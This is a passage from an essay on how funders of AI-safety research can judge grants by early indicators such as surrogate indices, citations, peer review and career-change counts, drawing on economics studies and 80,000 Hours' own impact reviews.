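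The researchers also had the hidden data, so they could test the assumptions. Surrogacy largely held. After they accounted for six quarters of results, the programme made almost no further difference to long-run employment. Comparability failed, as people in Riverside had an employment rate about one point lower over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early records. This changed the estimated effect little, probably because a shortfall that affects treated and untreated people equally cancels out when their averages are compared.

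Without the surrogacy and comparability assumptions, the early data do little to narrow down the effect. Athey and colleagues calculate that it could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points if surrogacy might fail in any way, or from −7.6 to +19.4 points if comparability might fail. They therefore recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

Success in one programme could be luck. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method on nine randomised trials in development economics that followed people for 5 to 20 years. The trials covered cash transfers, deworming pills, psychotherapy and other programmes in Africa, Asia and Latin America. For each trial, the researchers hid the late results, used the control group as the observational sample, estimated the long-term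 effect from earlier survey rounds, and compared the estimate with the real effect.

On average, the index underestimated the true effect by about 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ on the outcome). The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, so the index missed about half of it. Its estimates were more precise than those of the full trials, with standard errors 52% as large, but they were further from the true effect.

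Bernard and colleagues think missing surrogates explain part of the shortfall. Deworming might raise adult income by keeping children in school and by improving their social skills. If the survey recorded only schooling, the index would miss the income gained through social skills, and the estimate would be too low. If an unmeasured effect is harmful, as it was with the drugs in CAST, the estimate is too high, so whether an index is a safe minimum depends on what it leaves out. The prediction step also contributed to the shortfall, because it pulled people's predicted outcomes towards the average and shrank the gap between the treated and untreated groups.

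They also checked whether an index that predicted outcomes well would estimate treatment effects well. Across their data, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, and it had no clear relationship with the size of the error in the estimated effect. A funder that picks indicators by their correlation with success is selecting for how well they predict who will do well, which is a different task from measuring how much a treatment helped.

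How much the bias matters depends on the decision. If the index halves the estimated effect of every grant, it still ranks the grants in the right order, so the bias won't change a funder's choice of which of two teams to renew. But a funder that compared the halved estimate with the measured effect of bednets would seriously undervalue the grant.

Technology companies have the most practice at testing whether short-term indicators track long-term impact, because they run thousands of short experiments a year and care about what users do much later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that short-term and long-term effects seldom point in opposite directions. At Netflix, for example, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision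 after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The exceptions tend to involve quality. When Facebook removed some of its filters against low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

That is moderately encouraging for funders, but platforms have an easier problem. They usually want to know whether people will keep using a product, and they can measure whether people use it now. The participants found that it was often hard to find a better indicator than this simple early version of the final outcome. They also listed cases where it works badly, including rare, one-off events such as a travel booking. An AI catastrophe is a far more extreme example.

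### A grant example, and how talent breaks it

A funder could apply the linear recipe to research grants as follows, though the numbers in this example are invented. Historians have studied a field that finished its work long ago and scored the impact of 200 of its projects in points. For each project, the funder knows whether the method passed an independent test within a year and whether an outside group used it within two. A regression of impact on these two early indicators gives 20 points for passing the test and 10 for outside use.

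The funder now has 60 good applications and money for 30, so it draws lots. Two years later, 50% of the funded teams have passed the test, compared with 20% of the others, and outside groups use the work of 40% of the funded teams, compared with 20%. The recipe gives

20 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.2 = 8 points per grant.

If each grant costs $600,000, the funder is paying $75,000 per point.

Now suppose that some teams in the old field were exceptional, and that nobody recorded which. An exceptional team achieved 20 points more than an ordinary one, whatever its early results were. Exceptional teams were also more likely to show good early results:

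| Early results | Share of teams that were exceptional |
|---|---|
| Neither indicator | 20% |
| Outside use only | 40% |
| Passed the test only | 60% |
| Both indicators | 80% |

Teams that passed the test were therefore 40 percentage points more likely to be exceptional, which by itself explains 8 of the 20 points that the regression gave to passing. In the same way, talent explains 4 of the 10 points for outside use. The test and the outside use really contributed 12 and 6 points. Since the grant did not make anyone more talented, its true effect was

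12 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.8 points,

at a cost of $125,000 per point. The index overstated the effect by two-thirds, even though both indicators were useful and the lottery was perfectly fair.

Here the test fails as a surrogate for impact. An unfunded team that passes did so without help, so it is more likely to be exceptional than a funded team that passes. Even among teams that pass, knowing whether a team got the grant therefore helps predict its impact, which violates the Prentice criterion.

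The funder could reduce the error by recording more about each team beforehand, such as earlier publications or references, which are rough measures of talent. Athey and colleagues point out that two rough measures of the same skill usually leave less bias than one, though some remains. *Long-term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) gives a method for combining many unreliable measures of something nobody can observe directly. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes another correction for hidden common causes. All of these methods need data on final outcomes from some source.

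Without the lottery, the error can be much larger. Suppose the funder had picked the 30 most promising teams and the money had made no difference. The funded teams might still have passed the test 50% of the time and the rejected ones 20%, simply because the funder chose well. The recipe would again give 8 points per grant, even though the true effect was zero.

### What fails for AI-risk grants

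Funders try to pick the best teams, so funded teams would probably do better than unfunded ones even without the grant, which violates unconfoundedness. A funder could fix this by choosing among borderline applications by lottery, but the samples would be small. With 30 funded and 30 unfunded teams, a measured gap of 30 percentage points is compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 7 to 53. Few AI-safety funders make 30 similar grants in a round.

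Surrogacy probably fails as well. Talent affects both early results and impact, and many of a safety team's contributions, such as private advice to a developer or a student who later does important work elsewhere, don't show up in any indicator. Other effects can be harmful. For example, a popular technique might encourage earlier releases.

Even AI-safety grants made a few years apart may not be comparable. Sigerson and colleagues report that an index works well only among experiments of the same kind, and that one built on old experiments can go out of date. A detector that a developer adopted in 2022 ran on very different models from one adopted today, and the developer adopted it for different reasons. An index can also stop working once people aim at the measures in it, which a later section covers.

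The biggest problem is the missing observational sample. Nobody has a set of AI-risk grants with known effects on the risk from AI, so the regression that produces the weights cannot be run. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications when nobody has observed the treatment and the final outcome in the same people. A funder with no final outcomes at all is in an even weaker position. In the detector table, the column headed "Chance that the grant reduces risk, if this happens" serves as the surrogate index, but its values come from the funder's judgement instead of a regression. Funders can still check parts of that judgement in three ways.

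### Checking early signs against medium-term outcomes

Athey and colleagues suggest setting some intermediate results aside and testing whether the index predicts the treatment's effect on them. A funder can do a simpler version with its own closed grants. The funder looks up which indicators each grant had met by month 12, then asks someone who has not seen that list to find out what had happened by month 36.

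Suppose the funder has 40 old grants, and 12 of them passed an independent test in the first year. By month 36, developers were using the work from six of those 12 (50%) and from two of the other 28 (7%), which suggests the test is a useful early sign of adoption. But because only 12 grants passed, the 95% confidence interval for that 50% runs from about 21% to 79%, so the funder should treat 50% as a rough estimate in its next plan.

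The funder's own decisions can also distort the comparison. If it renewed the grants that passed the test, those teams had two more years of funding, and some of the later adoption is due to the renewal. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how, when good early results attract further investment, an index overstates the effect of the original treatment because it attributes the later investment's effects to the early results. A funder can reduce the distortion by comparing teams that received similar funding afterwards, though with 40 grants there may be few of them. It should also track down the teams it stopped funding, because they are most likely to be missing from its records.

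Even a perfect result would show only that an early indicator predicts a later one, not that either predicts impact. A doctor who checked in 1988 whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs in the first month predicted fewer extra beats in the sixth would probably have been reassured. The check would have compared two surrogates and missed that patients on the drugs were dying at more than twice the rate of patients not taking them.

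### Asking experts several years later

A funder can ask a panel to rate old grants when more is known about their impact. For grants made in 2021, a panel in 2026 could consider which methods still work with newer models, which ideas other teams built on, and how much later the same work would have appeared without the grant. The funder then checks which early indicators correlated with high ratings.

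Expert ratings have to be reasonably consistent to be a useful check on the indicators. If two experts' scores correlate at only 0.4, a single expert's score is mostly noise, and any link with the indicators will look weaker than it is. Averaging scores from several experts reduces the noise. By the standard formula for combining raters, the average of four such scores has a reliability of 4 × 0.4 / (1 + 3 × 0.4), or about 0.73. The funder should have each expert score the grants alone before any discussion, because otherwise the panel may defer to its most confident member.

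A harder problem is that the indicators can influence the experts' ratings. Experts know which papers became famous and which tools appeared in system cards, and they will tend to rate a famous paper highly partly because it is famous. The indicator then seems to predict impact when it has partly caused the rating. The funder could hide citation counts and authors' names, but experts will still recognise well-known work, and they need to know about adoption to judge what a grant changed. The funder can at least ask for specific facts, such as a decision that would have gone differently without the grant, and give less weight to ratings that lack them.

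Experts can also be wrong together. For example, a panel of cardiologists in 1986 would probably have rated the drugs in CAST highly. AI-safety researchers disagree more than cardiologists did, which makes a shared error less likely but also makes the ratings depend on whom the funder invites. It is worth including some panel members who doubt the approach they are rating, and reporting their scores separately.

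### Borrowing from older fields

In older research fields, some final outcomes have already arrived. Medical researchers can follow a line of work from the laboratory to the number of patients who survived, and researchers in computer security can see which methods reduced actual break-ins. A funder could take a sample of old projects in such a field, record the signs that were visible after two years, and see which of them predicted the eventual benefit. (The next section covers what researchers have learned about citations in this way.)

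The sample has to include grants that failed. Historians know about Ash Carter's briefing to Senators Nunn and Lugar because Soviet nuclear weapons were later dismantled, and briefings from 1991 that led to nothing are much harder to find. A funder should start from a complete list, such as every grant one foundation made in one year, even though many of them will be uninteresting. Bernard and colleagues mention a similar problem with their nine trials. Researchers usually pay for a long follow-up when the early results were good and they expect them to last, so the trials with long-term data may be the ones whose later results are easiest to predict.

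Nobody can test whether drug research is comparable enough to AI for the lessons to carry over. Drug regulators require proof that a treatment works, while AI developers can adopt a detector without any. But a funder can repeat the exercise in two or three older fields. If outside use predicted eventual benefit in medicine, computer security and nuclear safety, it would probably have some value as a predictor in AI safety too. If its weight were ten times larger in one field than in another, the funder should allow at least that much uncertainty about AI.

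For this reason, the older fields are better for ranking indicators than for supplying the percentages in a plan. If passing an independent test was a much better sign of impact than publishing a paper in all three of those fields, the funder has a good reason to pay for the test in month 12, but not to change the table's 3% to 4%.

A funder can also start collecting better data now. For every application, including those it rejects, it can record the early indicators and its own forecast, and email each team once a year to ask what happened. Teams that narrowly missed funding are the most useful to follow, because they are the closest thing the funder has to a control group.

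## Reading papers and citations

Citations are one of the few indicators that researchers have checked against later results on a large scale. Databases have recorded citations for decades, so anyone can compare a paper's citations in its first two years with those in the next ten. But most studies compare early citations with later ones, and only a few look at use outside research.

### What each count shows, and when

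A paper count shows that the team finished something and wrote it up. It is available the day the paper goes online, which is month ten for the hypothetical detector grant. But the funder learns little from it, having already given the team a 90% chance of getting that far.

Acceptance by a journal or conference adds the opinion of a few specialists. ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, collected about 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions, roughly four each. Reviewers mostly judge whether a paper is sound and new enough to publish. They rarely have time to run the code, and nobody asks them whether an AI developer would use the method. A decision takes a few months at a conference and often more than a year at a journal.

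A researcher who cites a paper may have built on it, criticised it, or only needed one more entry for a list of related papers. Citations are also the slowest of these signs. *Predicting publication long-term impact through a combination of early citations* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Felici, 2019) followed 123,128 Italian publications from 2004 to 2006. Of these, 77% had no citations at the end of the calendar year of publication, and 14% still had none three years later. AI papers probably collect citations faster, because researchers post them online at once and cite one another's work within weeks. Even so, if the funder decides in month twenty, a paper from month ten has had only ten months to attract citations.

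### How well early citations predict later ones

Abramo and colleagues used each paper's early citations, together with the average citation rate of its journal (the *impact factor*), to predict its citations after nine years. The share of the variation between papers that the predictions explained (R²) was 0.28 at the end of the publication year, 0.58 a year later, 0.71 after two years and 0.80 after three. The impact factor stopped improving the predictions after about two years.

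Some of this accuracy is automatic, because a paper's nine-year total includes the citations it received in its early years. Accuracy also varied widely with how often papers were cited. After three years, R² was 0.74 for the most-cited quarter of the papers that had any citations, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for the other three quarters. Part of that drop is a statistical effect, because there is less variation to explain among papers with similar early counts. But the errors were also larger. The typical prediction missed by 24% for the most-cited tenth of papers and by 52% for the least-cited tenth. A funder can therefore learn much more from a high early count than from a low one.

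Early citations are less predictive over longer periods. According to *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013), Jian Wang found only low correlations between citations in a short window and total citations over 31 years, and even lower ones for highly cited papers. This seems to conflict with the finding that the most-cited papers are the easiest to predict. However, the two studies used different methods, and a paper's standing may change considerably between its ninth year and its thirty-first.

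The usefulness of early citations also varies by field. *Groups of Highly Cited Publications* (2013) compared lists of the most-cited papers as the citation window grew by a year at a time. Each list shared at least 80% of its papers with the next after three to four years in physics, but only after five or more in mathematics. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman, 2015) describes an earlier result that is more worrying for AI. In mathematics and computer science, ranking papers by their journals' impact factors predicted later citations better than ranking them by early citations. A funder of AI safety can't easily switch to impact factors, since much of the field publishes at conferences or only online.

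Early citation counts work better for large groups of papers. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes a study of British research in the life and physical sciences in which citation statistics for many papers combined correlated strongly after one year with those after ten. A foundation comparing two programmes with 300 papers each can therefore use citations sooner than a funder judging two people with one paper each.

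### Why short windows miss novel work

The papers most likely to become very influential can start slowly, which is another problem for a funder looking for hits. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) counted citations over 15 years to about 660,000 research articles from 2001. They treated an article as novel if its reference list included two journals that no earlier article since 1980 had cited together. A new pair counted for more if the two journals had seldom been cited alongside the same other journals. They left out rarely cited journals, and pairs that nobody used again in the next three years. By this measure, 89% of articles had no novelty. The researchers called an article "highly novel" if it scored in the top 1% of its field.

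One of their examples is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a tissue-slicing machine inside an electron microscope. The microscope photographs the surface of a block of tissue, the machine shaves off a thin slice, and the process repeats, which lets researchers trace connections between nerve cells. Nine of the 171 journal pairs in the paper's references were new, and each linked a materials-science journal to one in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. The paper did not reach the top 1% of cited papers in biology until 2012.

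Over the full 15 years, a highly novel article had 57% higher odds of being among the top 1% most cited in its field than a comparable article with no new pairs. It also had 15% higher odds of being among the least-cited tenth. But highly novel articles were less likely than others to be in the top 1% when citations were counted over less than three years, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to gain a significant advantage.

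The late citations came mostly from other fields. Highly novel articles had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited by other fields, but they had no significant advantage in their own field, where they trailed for the first seven years. They also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of comparable articles. A funder that counted acceptances by prestigious journals instead of early citations would therefore keep much of the same bias against novel work.

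For a single grant, 57% higher odds is a modest difference. If 10 in 1,000 ordinary articles reach the top 1%, about 16 in 1,000 comparable highly novel ones do, so novelty alone is a poor reason to renew. Short citation windows do damage when used repeatedly, because a funder that ends every grant with few citations after two years will keep dropping unusual projects just before they would start to pull ahead, and these projects include a disproportionate share of the eventual hits.

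There is some doubt about what this score measures. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) compared two novelty scores with tags, such as "new finding", that biomedical experts had given to papers. The score that Wang and colleagues used agreed with only some of the tags, and Bornmann and colleagues question its use. The other score, based on how rare the journal pairs are rather than whether they are entirely new, did better. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher on it had about 7% more "new finding" tags.

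The criticism weakens the claim that novel papers start slowly, but not the finding that papers with unusual combinations of references do. A funder of AI safety will often see such papers, for example from a detector team that borrows from research on financial fraud or human lying.

### The best case: predicting medical use

Funders mostly care whether someone outside research will use the work. Medicine is a good place to test this, because clinical trials and treatment guidelines list the papers they rely on. In *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019) trained a computer program on 100,000 papers to predict whether a trial or guideline would later cite them, and tested it on another 100,000. The program used 22 facts about each paper, including its number of citations per year. Most of the others described the subjects of the paper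 and of the papers that cited it (for example, whether they concerned humans, animals or cells).

With only two years of citations, the program's predictions were right 84% of the time. Hutchins and colleagues compare this with 19% for chance, which makes the result look better than it is. The 19% appears to be the share of papers that a trial or guideline did cite, so a program that always predicted "no" would have been right about 81% of the time. The program's F1 score is a clearer measure. It combines how many of the program's picks were right with how many of the papers that were eventually cited it found, and it was 0.56. If 19 papers out of 100 will eventually receive a clinical citation and the program picks 19, a score of 0.56 means that about 11 of its picks would be right, compared with three or four if it picked at random.

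The program's predictions are useful, but they depend on much more than a citation count. Papers with 30 to 100 citations had a roughly even chance of a clinical citation, and 15% of papers with just eight citations also received one. To see what changed the predictions, the researchers took papers whose predicted chance had risen between the second year and the third, and replaced the third year's new citations with artificial ones. More citations of the same kind as before raised the score of only 35% of these papers. Citations from papers on molecules and cells slightly lowered the average score, while citations from papers on human disease, drugs and treatment raised it more than the real citations had. A funder can apply this without software by looking at who cites the work and how close those people are to using it.

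The program also predicted clinical citations better than experts' ratings did. Reviewers had rated how likely papers were to benefit human health, and when Hutchins and colleagues used 985 of those ratings to make the same predictions, they got 69% right, compared with 81% for the program. The comparison favours the program, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because they had trained it to predict clinical citations, while the experts were answering a broader question about health.

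A clinical citation shows only that clinical researchers used a paper, and many trials fail. Trials that reported positive results, or led to the next phase of testing, were only slightly more likely to have cited papers with the program's highest scores. Clinical citations can also miss important work. The discoveries about the body's daily clock that won the 2017 Nobel Prize had none after 33 years. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research*, which covers 43.3 million papers, found that citations only moderately predict whether a paper will appear in patents, guidelines or policy documents. Models that also used the title and abstract did much better.

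Nobody can build the same program for AI safety yet. It would need many thousands of old papers with known later use, and AI developers don't publish reference lists for their safety decisions as trials do. (A later section covers citations in government documents.)

### What is different about AI safety

Many AI-safety researchers publish first, or only, as preprints (papers posted online before peer review) or posts on sites such as the AI Alignment Forum. Citation databases cover preprints unevenly and mostly leave out forum posts, so a post that changed how three research groups design their tests can have no recorded citations. Forum votes are a poor substitute because they measure what regular readers liked when the post appeared.

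The field is also small, and many of its researchers cite each other. Suppose the detector paper has 24 citations by month twenty. The two researchers wrote six of the citing papers themselves, eleven come from three groups that share a supervisor or an office with them, and seven come from five unconnected groups. The useful count is the five unconnected groups, because one enthusiastic group can write many papers. If the same funder also pays four of those five groups, the count partly reflects the funder's taste, so the funder should list those four separately.

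Some of the most valuable results may never be published. A team that finds a reliable way to get a model past its safeguards might reasonably tell only the developers, because a paper would show others how to do it. A lack of papers in such a case is no evidence against the team. Before the grant starts, the funder and the team should agree on how the funder will check such work, for example through a confidential letter from the developer or a reader they both trust. Otherwise, a team that produced nothing could also claim that its results were too sensitive to publish.

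Citations, like adoption, can rise along with the risk that the research was meant to reduce. Researchers worried about AI risk helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. AI companies then used the method to make chatbots that far more people wanted. Papers on such a technique collect citations from people making models safer and from people making them more capable or profitable, so a funder should sort the citing papers by purpose before drawing conclusions from the total.

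### What cheap papers do to the counts

Language models have made papers much easier to write. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. It detected language model use from statistical traces in abstracts, then compared authors' output before and after their first paper with such traces against that of similar authors who showed none. Authors who started using language models posted 36% more papers on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on a biology preprint server and 60% more on a social science one.

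These figures show an association, and the researchers do not claim that language models caused all of it. An author who publishes more papers in a year gives the detector more chances to find traces of a language model. The detector also misses people who heavily edit the model's text. The study left out the core AI fields so that the boom in AI research would not distort the result, and its data end before much stronger models arrived.

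Submissions have risen steeply since then. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. The September 2025 figure was 26,646, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* Growth therefore sped up from 30% in the first year to 51% in the second. Submissions to the artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold over the two years. Some of that increase must come from more people working on AI, but arXiv's managers say that AI tools have removed the practical limit on how many papers one person can prepare.

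Gault (2026), writing for 404 Media, reports that arXiv's moderators are struggling to keep up with submissions. Since 1 October 2026, each author may submit at most two papers a month. A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so four colleagues could still post eight joint papers a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts the October total at 42,000 submissions.

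A funder that counts papers should count them by date of first submission, because counting by latest revision can exaggerate growth. In February 2026 Peter Woit, who writes a blog on physics and mathematics, reported that submissions in one branch of theoretical physics had nearly doubled in a year. In an update to *Looks Like it is Happening…*, he explained that he had counted papers by the date of their latest revision. Counted by first submission, January's papers had risen from 544 to 617, about 13%.

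Language models make papers easier to write, which weakens the paper count as an indicator mainly because more failed projects produce papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a funder's projects work. If 90% of the working projects and 45% of the failed ones produce a paper, then a project with a paper has a 67% chance of having worked. If language models raise those shares to 95% and 85%, the chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% chance for any project.

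Good prose has also become a less reliable sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication after peer review among papers without traces of language model use, but with a lower chance among papers with such traces. Reviewers' scores at ICLR in 2024 showed the same pattern. For a funder skimming a report, fluent writing may now be a sign of weaker work.

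The same flood of papers is straining peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AAAI conference received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Elsewhere, some reviewers use AI without labelling it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. The estimate comes from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, and has not been peer-reviewed. If it is even half right, some papers are now accepted on fewer human opinions than a funder would assume.

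Citation counts inflate too, because each extra paper cites others. Twenty citations in 2026 are probably a smaller achievement than twenty in 2023. The extra citations may also go mostly to fashionable topics, which would put an unusual project even further behind in its first two years. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists who use AI publish more and gain visibility, but collectively study a narrower range of subjects. Kusumegi and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary, since authors who adopted language models began citing slightly newer and less famous work.

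### A procedure for the funder

For the detector grant, and with invented thresholds and prices, a funder could proceed as follows.

1. **Before the first payment**, the researchers agree to name, in month twenty, the one or two pieces of work they most want the funder to judge. These can be papers, forum posts or confidential reports. The funder ignores the total number of papers, so splitting one result into four gains the team nothing. (Universities that reward long publication lists may still push the other way, as a later section discusses.)
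2. **In month twelve**, the funder checks only whether a first piece of work exists. If it doesn't, the funder asks why, and accepts "the method failed and here is how we know" as a good answer.
3. **In month twenty**, the funder lists everyone who has cited or openly used the named work. It removes the team and its close collaborators, counts groups instead of papers, and marks the groups that it also pays. It then notes what each group did with the work: ran it, extended it, criticised it, used it to make models more capable, or only mentioned it.
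4. **For comparison**, the funder draws 40 papers at random from those that other teams first posted on the same topic in the same month, and counts their citing groups in the same way. The work of applicants it narrowly rejected makes a second, smaller comparison group. If the detector paper is among the top ten of the 40, that is moderate evidence in its favour. If it is lower, the funder treats the count as uninformative.
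5. **Three years after the paper appeared**, and again after five, the funder repeats the count to check its early reading. The five-year count gives unusual work time to catch up.

Before any renewal, someone at the funder should spend an afternoon reading the named work. Paying outside experts makes sense when citation counts can't help and the experts' answer could change the decision. These cases include a paper with few citations and an unusual approach, work too sensitive to publish, a paper cited mainly by people building more capable models, and any plan to expand the team. Three experts working eight hours each at $150 an hour cost $3,600, or 0.6% of a $600,000 renewal. If the independent test in month twelve has already settled whether to renew, the funder doesn't need to pay the experts.

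At least one of the three experts should come from a neighbouring field, such as computer security or statistics, because Wang and colleagues found that a paper's own field was slowest to recognise unusual work. Before seeing any citation counts, each expert writes down which claim a developer would rely on, what evidence supports it, and how the detector would most likely fail on a model the authors did not choose. The medical comparison suggests that experts make mistakes too, but if all three find the work strong and nobody has cited it after ten months, the funder should go with the experts.

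## Reading hires and career changes

Some grants help people move into a field instead of funding papers. A fellowship, for example, gives promising researchers a mentor and a stipend for a few months, and later reports how many of them work on AI safety. Career advisers and recruiters report similar figures. A funder usually gets these numbers sooner than useful citation counts, and can check them by looking up where people work.

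### From a course to useful work

Suppose a physicist spends three months on a fellowship and then joins a nonprofit that tests AI models. The nonprofit interviewed her and pays her salary, which is better evidence of her ability than a certificate from the programme. But the fellowship reduced risk only if she would not have found such a job soon anyway, the nonprofit would not have hired someone just as good, and her work makes a difference. The placement is no evidence on the first two points. It is weak evidence on the third, because a nonprofit can publish reports that nobody reads and staff placed in government can be ignored.

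The useful work can also start long after the career change. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good and now concentrates on AI. Its *Annual review December 2017* reports that only about 40% of the people who made larger career changes that year were already having an impact. Another 30% had reached a milestone, such as entering graduate school, and the remaining 30% had changed their plans but not yet reached a milestone. A year earlier, 72% had been having an impact. The share fell because more people were heading into research, which takes years of training. 80,000 Hours therefore looked worse on this measure partly because it had moved towards the work it thought most valuable.

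### How 80,000 Hours scored career changes

80,000 Hours has documented unusually well how it tried to measure career changes, including what went wrong. Its 2015 *New definition of a significant plan change* counted a change whenever someone told the organisation that it had caused them to switch their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Staff left harder judgements, such as whether the person would have switched anyway, to a separate evaluation every year or two.

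The easiest way to raise such a count is to collect many small changes. In October 2015 the organisation therefore began to score each change at 0.1, 1 or 10 and to track the total in *impact-adjusted significant plan changes* (80,000 Hours, 2016). Someone who moved to a highly effective organisation largely because of 80,000 Hours typically scored 10. Pledging a tenth of one's income to charity scored 1, and moving to build better skills without a clear focus on a pressing problem scored 0.1.

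80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* reported 353 changes for 2015, worth 326.9 points. Two years later the organisation put the 2015 total at 263, probably because it had re-scored some people and now ended its reporting year in November. For 2017 it reported 1,410 changes worth 1,205 points, up 31% on 2016.

By then the staff had concluded that the best changes were worth far more than ten small ones, so they added scores of 100 and 1,000. On the new scale the 2017 total was roughly 2,400 points, about double the total for 2016. Multiplying out the review's counts shows where the points came from:

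| Score | Changes recorded in 2017 | Points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 728 | 73 | 3% |
| 1 | 632 | 632 | 25% |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 20% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 40% |

(These add up to 2,505, slightly more than the published total, probably because 80,000 Hours adds only the difference when it raises an earlier score.)

One person therefore accounts for about 40% of the year's impact. Without that case, points rose by about a quarter. 80,000 Hours had already recorded this person's career change in 2016. The organisation also valued its top cases in "donor dollars", meaning the extra donations to similar causes that would have done as much good. It thought it would have valued this case at about $3 million in 2016, but in 2017 it valued it at $20 million, with an 80% range from $0.7 million to $60 million. The estimated ratio of value to costs rose from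 5.2 to 9.3 with the case included, but the review found that it was flat without it.

A funder looking for hits should expect a very uneven total, so the 40% doesn't indicate bad accounting. But it does mean that the doubling in 2017 was mostly a change of opinion about one career. The dollar values were also shaky. They drew heavily on a survey of about 30 leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In 2016, respondents said they would pay $130,000 on average for an extra year of their latest hire's time. In 2017, the figures were $400,000 a year for a junior person and $1.2 million for a senior one. 80,000 Hours later wrote that it should have been more sceptical of its talent survey.

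The total was misleading in the other direction a year later. 80,000 Hours (2019) recorded ten new changes scored at 100 in 2018, as many as in all earlier years combined, but total points fell, mainly because no new change scored 1,000. Staff had estimated only a 25–50% chance that one would. If the 1,000-point case is left out of the 2017 figure, total points rose by 31%.

### What the follow-up interviews found

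Open Philanthropy supplied half of the money in a 2017 fundraising round for 80,000 Hours. One of its analysts, Ajeya Cotra, contacted some of the people behind the top career changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, some of them described a significantly smaller role for the organisation than the review had claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the impact of the recorded changes by a factor of two.

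80,000 Hours then re-examined its own cases and found that five of the 21 scored at 100 or more in the 2018 review did not meet its new, stricter standard. It was unsure how large the overall correction should be, but thought the new standard was close to Cotra's.

The factor of two came on top of earlier discounts. 80,000 Hours had already discounted each case for the chance that the change would have happened anyway, sometimes by 80% or more and sometimes by 20% or less. Those discounts were still too small, particularly for people who already had ties to effective altruism, because friends or other groups might well have steered them the same way. A funder reading unadjusted testimonials should probably discount the impact they describe by more than half.

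The staff also found a mistake in how they valued a *speed-up*, where someone enters a field sooner than they otherwise would have. One person in the 2018 review estimated that 80,000 Hours had led him to move into direct work two years earlier. That is worth much less than redirecting a whole career. It is also worth less than two full years of work, because he would otherwise have arrived two years later with more skills from his old job. The old system had not properly counted those skills.

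Cotra's check took much less work than the scoring system. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded around 6,000 points, about half of them from the 21 people scored at 100 or more. A funder could have tested about half of the claimed impact by phoning those 21 people, which would have taken perhaps a week. 80,000 Hours conceded that many donors did not find the scoring system useful and that it often did not help staff set priorities either.

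### Two replacements and their faults

In 2019 the organisation, which then had the equivalent of roughly 13 staff, spent about one year of full-time work on two new systems. One was used to examine the top career changes in depth and measure them in *discounted impact-adjusted peak years*. The unit is a year of someone's most productive work, weighted by the value of the job, with later years counting for less.

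This was more careful, but the staff member who had run the evaluation later listed serious faults in it. The figures arrived years late and took hundreds of hours to produce. Raters often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier ratings. Most of the evidence came from interviews by 80,000 Hours staff, whom the people interviewed may have wanted to please. The organisation could not publish the case studies, and the measure captured only a small part of the organisation's impact and none of its side effects. The staff member no longer relied on any single figure, and weighed the case studies alongside several surveys, user data and impressions of the quality of the organisation's work.

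The other system counted *criteria-based plan changes*, which are quicker to rate. Someone qualified by taking a different job or graduate course, if there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said the organisation had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the criteria. Staff read the answers and found 19 cases that seemed most impressive and 69 that seemed moderately so. A grantee could truthfully report any of these numbers. Even 266 overstates how many changes 80,000 Hours caused, because someone who just met the 30% threshold had a 70% chance of making the same move anyway.

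For 2020, 80,000 Hours reported 188 criteria-based changes and a net 11 new top changes, after adding 12 and removing one on review. It also concluded that 2018 and 2019 had each produced fewer changes than 2017, despite a larger budget. A funder deciding on renewal at the end of 2018 would not have had that comparison.

### What the organisation publishes now

80,000 Hours (2025) reviewed the period from 2023 to mid-2025. It mostly reported activity and placements, and gave no total for plan changes. People spent about 579,000 hours with the organisation's content in 2024, and it knew of 142 people who found a job or another opportunity, such as a volunteer project or a grant, through its job board that year. The organisation was not raising money and nearly skipped the review. It warned that the short version it published was more positive than a longer one would have been.

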